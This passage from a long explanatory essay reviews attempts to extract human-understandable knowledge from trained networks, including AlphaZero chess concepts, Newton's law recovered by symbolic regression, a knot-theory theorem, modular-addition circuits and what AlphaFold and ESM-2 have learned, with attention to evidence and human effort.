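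The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. The players may have warmed up, or they may have learned that the answer to these puzzles was usually a move they would normally reject. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that such a hint is less likely to affect top players than others because top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it. A player who solves none of 12 puzzles and then sees 12 surprising answers has good reason to try surprising moves in the next round, whatever the concepts are.

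The team also trained the student network on random positions as a control, but had no equivalent control for the world champions. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a comparable design for people. Learners practised two basic chess tactics, forks and pins, and saw the best moves with no explanation, an empty explanation or a useful one. The team could have added a control without recruiting anyone else by giving each champion some final puzzles on concepts that only the other players had studied. If players had improved as much on those puzzles as on the concepts they had studied, that would have suggested the gains came from practice or a general taste for odd moves.

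Even if the lessons caused the gain, the players may have acquired only a feel for similar positions. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) distinguishes extraction, in which people turn a machine's unspoken knowledge into explicit statements, from assimilation, in which it becomes unspoken human knowledge. The grandmasters' lessons look like assimilation, because the players saw examples without labels or explanations and the researchers scored them on their moves.

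*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a learner predicts whether the machine's concept is present in a new position. The grandmasters did not have to do this. A player could find AlphaZero's move for some other reason, or recognise the concept but miscalculate the move. The proposed lesson would also be a conversation, with the machine giving examples and setting quizzes to expose gaps in the learner's understanding.

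Nobody put any of the concepts fully into words. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. They describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces, which would fit many good chess moves. They also found connections between the vector and named concepts, including gaining space and recapturing pieces. They concede that it may not be clear what their example positions have in common.

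They argue that words are tied to existing ideas, so any description of a new concept will sound like an old one, and a truly new concept may need a new term. They used puzzles for this reason. That is a fair reason to start with examples, as chess coaches also do, but it makes the novelty claim harder to assess, because a player can't compare an unstated idea with what is already in chess books. The grandmasters showed only that they could sometimes use the concepts, which is less than reconstructing them.

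An explicit statement of a concept can also help people apply it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples alone, but could apply it to new cases when given a definition that a program had learned. Chess champions may be unusually good at doing without such a definition. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that most players, especially non-experts, often can't follow the sequences of moves that engines recommend.

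### What the experiment cost

The preprint by Schut and colleagues reports the scale of some of the work and how many hours the researchers asked of the players, but it omits the main expenses of the research.

| Cost | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 1,308 games, 3,974 positions and searches of 10,000 simulations; about 98% of candidates filtered out | Researchers' hours and total computing |
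| Stating | Puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations; rough descriptions of a few concepts | Time spent preparing them; what a full statement would take |
| Checking | Tests on student networks; about four hours of puzzle-solving requested from each grandmaster | Computing for the student networks; researchers' hours |
| Learning | About one hour of study requested from each grandmaster | Time actually spent; how long the gains lasted; what weaker players would need |

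The team asked the four players for about 20 hours in total, with only four hours for studying AlphaZero's answers, or roughly four or five minutes per puzzle. If the players kept to this schedule, learning took little time, but few people in the world could have taken their place, and they still missed more than half of the final puzzles. Schut and colleagues think more time might have produced deeper insight. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which is how Go professionals were studying when their openings improved most clearly.

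The method is easier to repeat than the full experiment. The team used cvxpy, a free optimisation package, and published the puzzles. They could not release AlphaZero's code or games, which are proprietary, or the players' individual answers, which are private. Another group would probably start from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, and would have to find its own concepts and recruit its own grandmasters.

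### Later work on chess models

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with grandmasters. Researchers have mostly worked on finding and describing concepts, which doesn't require grandmasters. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also compares good and inferior continuations, but uses a sparse autoencoder to look for the features that distinguish them. Finding concepts this way could take less work, because one trained autoencoder supplies many features, while Schut and colleagues had to solve a separate problem for each vector. The project released its code.

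In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in the deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. Accuracy could also fall because the deeper layers are used to choose a move, as McGrath and colleagues suggested for AlphaZero, so the drop doesn't show that these layers contain new chess knowledge.

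Some of what such a model has learned may not be worth teaching. According to the preprint of the same paper, the transformer's rating drops from 2750 to near amateur level in Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Much of its skill therefore seems to depend on familiar patterns, and a concept taken from it might fail in unfamiliar positions.

*Chessformer* (2026) reports highly interpretable features in another transformer, Maia-3. Because this network handles each square separately, researchers can see where on the board a feature is active as well as which positions activate it. Many features correspond to forks and pins and respond most strongly on the squares involved. That makes them much easier to name than the vectors from AlphaZero, but players have known about forks and pins for centuries. Maia models learn to predict the moves that people make,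 so they are also less likely to contain ideas that people lack.

The most direct attempt to put an engine's knowledge into words does not use the network's activations. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, compare the continuation after an engine's move with the continuation after another move, and have a language model look for properties that appear in only one of the two. They score an explanation by how well its ideas carry over to new positions. Language models did surprisingly badly when asked directly for an explanation, and the new method nearly tripled their average score. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without further tuning.

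A motif can pass this test without being what led the engine to choose the move. That may not matter to a player who only wants to improve, as long as the advice works. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes a way to test whether it does. Players with low, medium and high ratings each solve 30 puzzles: ten with no advice, ten with a strategy written by a person and ten with one written by a language model. The kind of advice given for each puzzle varies between groups, so an easy set of puzzles can't make one kind look better than another.

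## Turning a trained network into a formula or an algorithm

The grandmasters picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples, but nobody wrote those ideas down in full. For a few other networks, people have produced a formula or procedure that anyone can work through on paper to get nearly the same answers. This is possible only when what the network has learned has a short description, as gravity and addition do. Many chess endings seem not to have one.

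Some researchers look for the short description by treating part of a network as a black box and searching for a formula that matches its outputs. Others trace the calculation through the weights until they recognise an algorithm. Tracing the weights mostly takes people's time, while fitting a formula mostly takes computing, if someone has already designed a network with a part worth fitting.

### A network that contained Newton's law

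In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the motions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They used NASA's records of each body's position and velocity every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing.

For each pair of bodies, the network takes the distance and direction between them, plus one learned number for each body, and produces a vector e. It then computes the acceleration of body i as

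aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) · Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

where vᵢ is the learned number for that body. Newton's second law has the same form, with force in place of e and mass in place of v. The team also made the vector from i to j equal and opposite to the vector from j to i, which is Newton's third law. The network had to learn the masses and the rule for the force.

The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2 per cent. The team then recorded 500 examples of what went into and came out of the part that computes e, and gave them to PySR, a free symbolic regression program. PySR combined the inputs by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. It tested more than 100 million formulas and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its extra complexity. The winner was

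F = −G·M₁·M₂·**r**/r³

where **r** is the vector between the bodies and r is its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation.

The formula was better than the network it came from. Orbits computed with the formula stayed accurate for longer than those computed with the network, which drifted from the real ones after several months. When the team put the formula into the network and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The formula should also hold at distances far outside the training data, where the network would be unreliable.

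Searching for the formula directly in the orbits would have taken far longer. Ten symbols can form a trillion strings of length 12, and a direct search would have to fit 31 unknown masses at the same time. Training a network is quick by comparison, because the training procedure calculates which way to adjust each weight. Once the network has isolated the force between two bodies, finding a formula for that force is a much smaller search problem.

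However, people supplied much of the physics. Besides two of Newton's laws, Lemos and colleagues built in the assumption that the force doesn't depend on where the solar system is or which way it faces, and they chose units that suit very large ranges of distance. They say the rediscovery was possible only with such assumptions. The orbit models of Vafa and colleagues, which failed to learn Newtonian mechanics, show what can happen without them. Stating the law took little work because one part of the network was set aside to represent it.

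The same approach has produced at least one previously unknown formula. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes earlier work in which Cranmer and colleagues applied it to a detailed simulation of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. They obtained a formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures.

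### Force laws in a dusty plasma

Physicists at Emory University tried a similar design on dusty plasma, a real system whose laws they did not fully know. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with charged specks of dust floating in it. The journal PNAS published their results in 2025, and Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) presented them as a rare case of AI discovering new physical laws.

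*Learning force laws in many-body systems*, a 2023 preprint by Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, describes five experiments with between 9 and 18 plastic particles, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across. The team tracked every particle in three dimensions. The experiment with 15 particles lasted 49.4 seconds, with 200 measurements a second. Three small networks, trained together, split each particle's horizontal acceleration into parts due to forces from the other particles, forces from the surroundings, and drag.

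In every experiment the model explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the accelerations it was tested on. Yu and colleagues note that the typical error is about √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance explained. That is between 6 and 9 per cent for their five experiments, so Emory made the model sound more accurate than it is when it announced an accuracy of more than 99 per cent.

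A model can also fit the total acceleration well but split it wrongly among the forces, since an error in one force can offset an error in another. The team therefore estimated each particle's mass twice, once from the drag and once from the forces between particles. The two estimates agreed closely.

To turn the learned forces into physical quantities, the team fitted them to a formula that physicists already used:

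force = (A/ρ)·(1/ρ + 1/λ)·e^(−ρ/λ)

Here ρ is the horizontal distance between two particles, A depends on their charges, and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the force fades with distance. In textbook theory, λ depends only on the plasma. In the fits, it grew with the size of the particles and varied almost threefold between pairs. In simple theory, a particle's charge is also proportional to its mass to the power 1/3, but the fitted exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure.

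To test whether the method itself created these departures, the team simulated a plasma that obeyed the textbook rules. The model recovered a power of 0.31 and almost no link between screening length and size, so the departures in the real data are probably genuine. Researchers had already reported one of them in an earlier experiment, where screening length grew with particle size. Yu and colleagues can't explain why the power changes. The most obvious cause, collisions between ions and gas atoms, should push it below 1/3.

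The claim of new laws is therefore too strong. The team found that two common assumptions fail and measured by how much, which is useful and hard to do by other means. They did not search for a new formula, and the old one visibly misses part of the force they measured and covers only particles at the same height. At different heights the forces are not equal and opposite, because ions streaming past each particle leave a wake beneath it. The upper particle can attract the lower one while the lower one repels it. The network describes that force, but nobody has yet put it in a compact formula.

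Training the networks took two to three hours on a desktop computer, but designing them took much longer. According to Emory University, four researchers met weekly for more than a year before they found the right structure, which turned out to be fairly simple. If each meeting lasted an hour, the meetings alone took at least 200 hours of expert time.

*Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, a conference abstract by Yu, Burton and colleagues, reported a new scaling law with a single power of 0.74, but the later preprint reports a range of powers that depends on pressure. A formula fitted under one set of conditions can be mistaken for a general law.

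### From a knot predictor to a theorem

In mathematics, people can go further and prove that a formula holds in every case. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from DeepMind and two universities did this for knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others measure the geometry of the space around the knot. The team suspected an undiscovered link between the signature and these geometric invariants.

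They trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements, using a set of 2.7 million knots. It was right for 78 per cent of the knots it had not seen, against a baseline of 25 per cent, and was never off by more than 2. The team inferred that the signature was probably related to the measurements, but they could not tell from this how.

Next they used attribution, which estimates how much each input matters. For every measurement xᵢ, they calculated the average size of ∂L/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the network's error L changes when xᵢ changes slightly. Three measurements stood out, and a new network that received only those three did just as well as the original.

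All three describe the surface of a tube around the knot. Cut open and laid flat, this surface is a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes around it. The network had picked out the length of λ and the two coordinates of μ, which mathematicians write as a single complex number. After plotting the data, the mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope:

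slope = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part. The slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle and grows as it leans over. For a knot called 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of about −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the signature is −8. A straight line fitted to the slope alone predicted signatures with 78 per cent accuracy, so this one number could replace the whole network.

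The team's first conjecture was false, although several large datasets supported it. It said that twice the signature, 2σ, differs from the slope by at most a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. The team built about 36,000 unusual knots to look for counterexamples, and found some. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains why the conjecture fails. Giving three parallel strands of a knot q full twists lowers the slope by about 9q and twice the signature by about 8q, so the gap between them grows by about q. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so with enough twists the gap exceeds any bound based on volume alone.

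The theorem that they went on to prove is

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

for every hyperbolic knot K, the most common type. The new term, inj(K), is the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. It shrinks as the strands twist, which loosens the bound by enough to cover the counterexamples. The proof makes no use of the network. It constructs a surface with the knot as its edge and applies an older theorem that calculates the signature from any such surface.

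Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians on the project, points out in *Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures* (2023) that the measurements the team needed to repair the conjecture were fourth and fifth in the attribution ranking. He also warns that machine learning tends to ignore outliers. A network can score well while being wrong about rare knots, but one such knot is enough to disprove a conjecture.

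In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) argues that the network contributed little. He divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two. He thinks it showed only that three measurements largely predict the signature, and that conventional statistics would probably have shown the same. He seems right, given how simple the relationship is. According to Lackenby's slides, the team's first clue was that the signature and the real part of μ tend to have the same sign, which is visible on an ordinary scatter plot. But nobody had made that plot, and training the network took only a few hours on one graphics processor.

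Davis accepts that the network contributed more to the project's other result, which concerns the symmetries of ordered lists. The inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 nodes, too large for a person to take in. Attribution highlighted one type of connection that the mathematicians had not expected to matter, which led them to a theorem about how to break the graphs into simpler pieces.

### Reading addition out of the weights

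Addition requires no new mathematics, so a network trained to add is a good test of whether people can reconstruct everything a network does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. They trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those sums and failed on the others. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all the others right.

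The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, a, and does the same for the second, b. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

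cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which wraps around to 37. At frequency 14, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn. Without the whole turns, 100 becomes 140.2° and 50 becomes 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The first identity gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, and the second gives −0.504, which are the cosine and sine of 210.3°. The number 37 also becomes 210.3°, so its score is (−0.864)² + (−0.504)² = 1.

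One frequency is not enough, because 29 and 45 land within 3.2° of 37's angle and score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5, while 29 and 45 each get about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The network's table of numbers was made up almost entirely of a few waves, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. The weights that produce the final scores matched ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, with less than 0.55 per cent left over. Of the 512 neurons in the main layer, 433 closely followed a simple expression in sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those 433 neurons with their expressions raised the network's error by only 3 per cent.

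The most convincing tests removed parts of the calculation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while keeping only those five cut its error by 70 per cent, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten waves from the signal that feeds the final scores made the network do worse than random guessing.

Even so, the account describes only one network and others close to it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained on the same sums with different settings had learned different circuits. Three years after the original work, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treated exactly how a network gets from its waves to the right answer as an open question, and offered a detailed theory for a simpler design. Other tasks may be even harder. *Towards Empirical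 Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some operations in the same kind of arithmetic have no known exact algorithm of this sort, so researchers don't know what to look for in the weights.

### Two accounts of how networks multiply permutations

An account can pass tests like these and still be wrong about how the network works. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work on addition to cover groups, which are collections of operations that can be carried out one after another. Its main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Given two rearrangements, a and b, the network has to name the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as doing b and then a.

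Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement g by a matrix ρ(g), a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the earlier algorithm is a special case of this one.

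The evidence looked as good as it had for addition. Two representations, one made of 4 × 4 matrices and one of single numbers, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Keeping only that part reduced the error by 70 per cent. The lookup tables used only 17 of the 120 independent directions available to them, 16 for the matrices and one for the single number.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same task and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network sorts rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized sets, such as all the rearrangements that move the card in place 1 to place 3. If b moves a card from place 1 to place 3, and a moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then ab moves the card from place 1 to place 5. A few such facts are enough to identify ab, so the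 network never has to multiply general matrices.

Most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Whether a rearrangement moves the card in place 1 to place 3 can be calculated as a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries in the 4 × 4 matrix, so a network that sorts rearrangements into blocks this way would use the same 16 directions. The single number indicates whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, which also sorts rearrangements into blocks. Chughtai and colleagues had also read ρ(ab) from the network's last hidden layer, but any network that answers correctly must have information about ab by that layer, whichever method it uses.

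Deleting a direction shows that the network uses the information there, but not what it does with it. For addition, the team had also matched individual neurons to terms in the formula, which narrows the possibilities further. In the permutation case, careful researchers still disagreed about the algorithm, even though the network was tiny, they understood the task completely, and they could draw on a well-developed branch of mathematics.

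### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A disagreement like this is hard to settle while each side chooses its own tests. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes a common standard, which is how much an explanation helps someone prove that the network is accurate.

Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is, without understanding how it works, by running it on every possible input. But this can take many steps. A network trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, for example, has 16,777,216 possible inputs. Someone who knew that the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output could instead check how it weighs each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and how it copies each of the 64 numbers, then work out how much the rest of the network could change the result. This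 takes far fewer steps, but the accuracy it guarantees is usually lower than the network's true accuracy.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A good explanation keeps the calculation short and the guaranteed accuracy close to the true one. A wrong explanation leaves a large unexplained remainder, so the program may guarantee only a very low accuracy, however persuasive the explanation sounds.

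Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. They found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs, and that explanations that match the network more closely give better guarantees. The main obstacle was that real weights differ from any simple account by many small errors with no pattern. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up in the worst direction. The method can therefore score a correct explanation poorly when the network is messy. It also measures how well an explanation fits the network, not how easily a person can learn it.

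The method has since helped with the dispute over permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both earlier accounts had missed, and turned their fuller account into compact proofs. Both earlier accounts had identified something real, but neither alone explained enough to give a useful guarantee that the network would get its answers right.

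### Network size and human effort

All the networks in these cases are tiny by current standards, and few of the projects recorded how long people worked.

| Case | Weights (approximate) | Computing reported | People's time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (Lemos and colleagues) | 34,000 | More than 100 million formulas tested | None |
| Dusty plasma (Yu and colleagues) | 3,300 | 2–3 hours of training on a desktop | More than a year of weekly meetings among four people |
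| Knots (Davies and colleagues) | 200,000 | Several hours of training on one graphics processor | None |
| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 227,000 | 40,000 passes through about 3,800 sums | "significant amounts of manual effort", with no hours given |

Davis gives the figure for knots, and the other three can be calculated from the layer sizes in each paper. The longest recorded human effort was on the smallest network, but it went into designing a network whose parts would be easy to interpret. The knot team used a standard design without tuning it and put their effort into the mathematics afterwards. There are too few figures to tell how human effort grows with network size, even among small networks.

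There is better evidence about studying a second network of the same kind. Chughtai and colleagues could start from the finished account of addition, and much of their evidence follows the same pattern. But when they retrained the same design from a different random start, the network often learned different representations, and in a different order. A researcher who knows the general method knows what to look for, but still has to examine each new network to find out which version it has learned. Nanda and colleagues concluded that people would need to automate this work before applying it to much larger models.

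## What protein models know and what biologists have learned from them

Newton's law and modular addition each fit in a few lines, so people could extract them from a network and use them without it. Biologists have mostly used AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for its predictions. Researchers rely on these in drug discovery and protein engineering, but nobody has extracted rules from the program that would let a person work out the shape of a new protein.

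### What AlphaFold takes in and gives out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape that helps determine what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids and predicts the positions of the atoms, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

AlphaFold also uses the protein's evolutionary relatives. It searches databases for similar sequences and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. Suppose residues 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes residue 12 larger, the protein may work better once another mutation has made residue 80 smaller. Columns 12 and 80 therefore tend to change together, even though the residues are far apart along the chain. Biologists call this coevolution, and they used it to predict contacts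 long before AlphaFold. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, note that AlphaFold's accuracy drops considerably without coevolutionary information.

Determining a structure by experiment takes far more work than predicting it. In X-ray crystallography, a laboratory produces and purifies the protein, tries to grow crystals of it and measures how they scatter X-rays. This can take months, and some proteins never form usable crystals. A prediction takes only computing, and according to *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), programs such as ESMFold, a relative of AlphaFold from Meta, have cut the computing time from days to seconds. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions with experiments in detail but doesn't give the price or the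 hours for either. For a rough comparison, people could download predictions for 200 million sequences by 2023, while the main archive of experimental structures held roughly 200,000 after half a century of work.

Predictions also make some experiments easier. X-ray measurements lose part of the information needed to work out a protein's structure, but crystallographers can often recover it if they already have a model that closely resembles the protein. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, predictions have served as that model even when every candidate from the archive had failed.

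### Comparing predictions with crystals

A crystal experiment produces a density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are, and scientists fit the atoms into it. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 of these maps. They built the maps without using the structures already deposited in the archive, so the maps were not biased toward those structures. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited structures.

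Part of the gap came from predictions that were right locally but slightly distorted overall. When the team bent each prediction to remove this distortion, the correlation rose to 0.67. Proteins are also flexible, so even two good experiments on the same protein disagree a little. The team measured this disagreement using 926 pairs of structures, each pair showing the same protein in different kinds of crystal. The typical difference within a pair was 0.6 ångströms, compared with 1.0 between a prediction and its deposited structure. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.

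The confidence scores were a useful guide to which parts of a prediction to trust:

| AlphaFold's confidence in a residue | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two kinds of crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

One residue in ten was badly misplaced even where AlphaFold's confidence was very high. Terwilliger and colleagues also checked side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the main chain and often touch a drug or another protein. At residues with moderate to high confidence, 20 per cent of the side chains differed from the deposited structure, and 7 per cent clearly contradicted the experimental data. The papers describing these proteins singled out 733 residues, and 7 per cent of those were also wrong, so errors were no rarer in the places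 biologists cared about most.

A biologist can use AlphaFold's confidence scores to decide where an experiment is worth doing, without knowing why the predictions are right elsewhere. But only 36 per cent of the residues in human proteins have very high confidence scores, compared with 86 per cent in the sample that Terwilliger and colleagues studied. Many of the uncertain regions probably have no fixed shape. The predictions also leave out the small molecules and ions that bind to a protein and can change its structure. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

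### Did AlphaFold solve protein folding?

Terwilliger and colleagues cite two commentaries from 2022 with opposite titles, "Structural biology is solved—now what?" and "The protein-folding problem: not yet solved". Part of the disagreement is over whether the folding problem means predicting a protein's final shape from its sequence or explaining how physical forces bring the chain to that shape. AlphaFold has largely solved the prediction problem for many single proteins, though its predictions are less accurate than a good experiment.

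The best argument that a protein model has also learned something about what makes one shape more stable than another starts from physics. A protein generally settles into a low-energy shape determined by its own sequence. There are far too many possible shapes to try them all. A program that regularly finds the right one may have learned how to compare their stability, and used the sequences of related proteins only to narrow the search.

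Sceptics reply that AlphaFold depends on the sequences of related proteins, which a protein folding in a cell has no access to. *Match and Correct* (Khire, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies that support the sceptics. Skolnick and colleagues argued that AlphaFold recognises a known type of fold from evolutionary data and then makes fairly small adjustments. Outeiral and colleagues found that the intermediate structures inside programs like AlphaFold don't seem to follow the path a real protein takes as it folds. Khire and colleagues add that AlphaFold could be both recognising folds and scoring their stability.

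### An energy function that people can't read

Roney and Ovchinnikov tested whether AlphaFold can distinguish accurate protein structures from inaccurate ones without evolutionary information. They gave it a protein's sequence and a decoy, which is a candidate structure that might be right or wrong. They entered the decoy as a template, an input normally used for known structures of related proteins. They withheld the sequences of related proteins and removed nearly all the decoy's side-chain atoms, which would have revealed its own sequence. They scored the decoy by multiplying two of AlphaFold's confidence measures by the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output structure.

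They did this for 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The ranking by AlphaFold's score had an average correlation of 0.925 with the true ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, reached 0.831, and Rosetta, a program with a hand-designed energy function, reached 0.760. AlphaFold may have seen some of the 133 proteins in training, so the team also used new proteins from CASP14, a blind test for structure prediction. AlphaFold's score beat every method entered there for judging decoys.

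The same network predicted structures badly when it had neither related sequences nor a template. Its predictions for the 133 proteins had an average TM-score of 0.408. This score measures the similarity of two structures from 0 to 1, and structures with the same overall fold usually score above 0.5. Roney and Ovchinnikov infer that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function and needs coevolutionary data to find the lowest-energy region. To test this, they linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose structures and the other to score them. This wider search clearly improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

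They use "energy" to mean any score that is best near the true structure and tracks how likely a shape is. They don't claim it equals the physical energy. A network could learn such a score from the statistics of real proteins, without representing the forces between atoms. The experiment is strong evidence that AlphaFold can score shapes accurately, but much weaker evidence that it uses physics to do so.

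The knowledge also stays inside the network. Rosetta's scoring function is the least accurate in this comparison, but it is the only one that people can explain. Biologists can read it term by term because people wrote it, but they can evaluate AlphaFold's only by running AlphaFold.

### Fragments that tend to touch

Protein language models make it easier to study what a network has stored, because they don't receive related sequences with each input. They are trained to predict hidden amino acids in millions of sequences. ESMFold bases its predictions on one of these models, ESM-2, so any evolutionary information it uses must already be in its weights.

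*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) compares three explanations of how ESM-2 does this. ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding, memorised a separate model for each protein family, or stored which short fragments tend to touch each other, regardless of family.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence against the programs having learned the physics of folding came from shortened proteins. Cells sometimes make a version of a protein with a piece missing, and the rest often fails to fold. One such version of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of the protein's helices. AlphaFold, ESMFold and a third program, OmegaFold, all predicted that the rest would keep nearly the same shape as in the complete protein, within about 1 ångström. That shape is physically unlikely because it would expose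 a water-repelling patch that the missing helices normally cover. The programs probably made similar errors on many of the 18 shortened proteins in the test, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has determined these proteins' real shapes. If AlphaFold's confidence score tracked physical energy well, it should have been low for structures with the exposed patch, but it was 94.3 out of 100 for one shortened myoglobin.

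To choose between the other two explanations, the team hid all of a protein from ESM-2 except two fragments of 11 residues that touch in the folded protein, then revealed more of the sequence. Residues next to the fragments helped about three times as much as random ones. If the model had to recognise the whole protein, residues from anywhere should have helped about equally. For fragments close together in the chain, revealing about 16 neighbours on each side was enough to recover half of the contacts.

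The contacts often appeared suddenly. In a starch-binding protein called SusD, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices nearly 200 residues apart when given 13 neighbouring residues on each side, but the full contact when given 14. This looks like the model matching the sequence to a stored fragment. But the visible stretches could have helped it identify the whole protein in some cases, so the test doesn't rule out memorised folds altogether.

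A rough calculation also supports this. A protein of 256 residues has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair needs 400 numbers, one for each combination of two amino acids. Covering about 20,000 families would take 261 billion numbers. If each residue needs entries only for the four or so others it is likely to touch, the total falls to 4 billion. ESM-2 stops improving much at about 3 billion weights, so it could hold a table of likely contacts but not a table of all pairs.

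This is an advance in understanding the model, and a person can state it in a sentence. But it doesn't let anyone predict a protein by hand, because the useful part is the table itself, as with chess endgame databases. Coevolution was already a standard idea in biology, so people mostly learned that the network stores it efficiently.

### Matching features to what biologists already know

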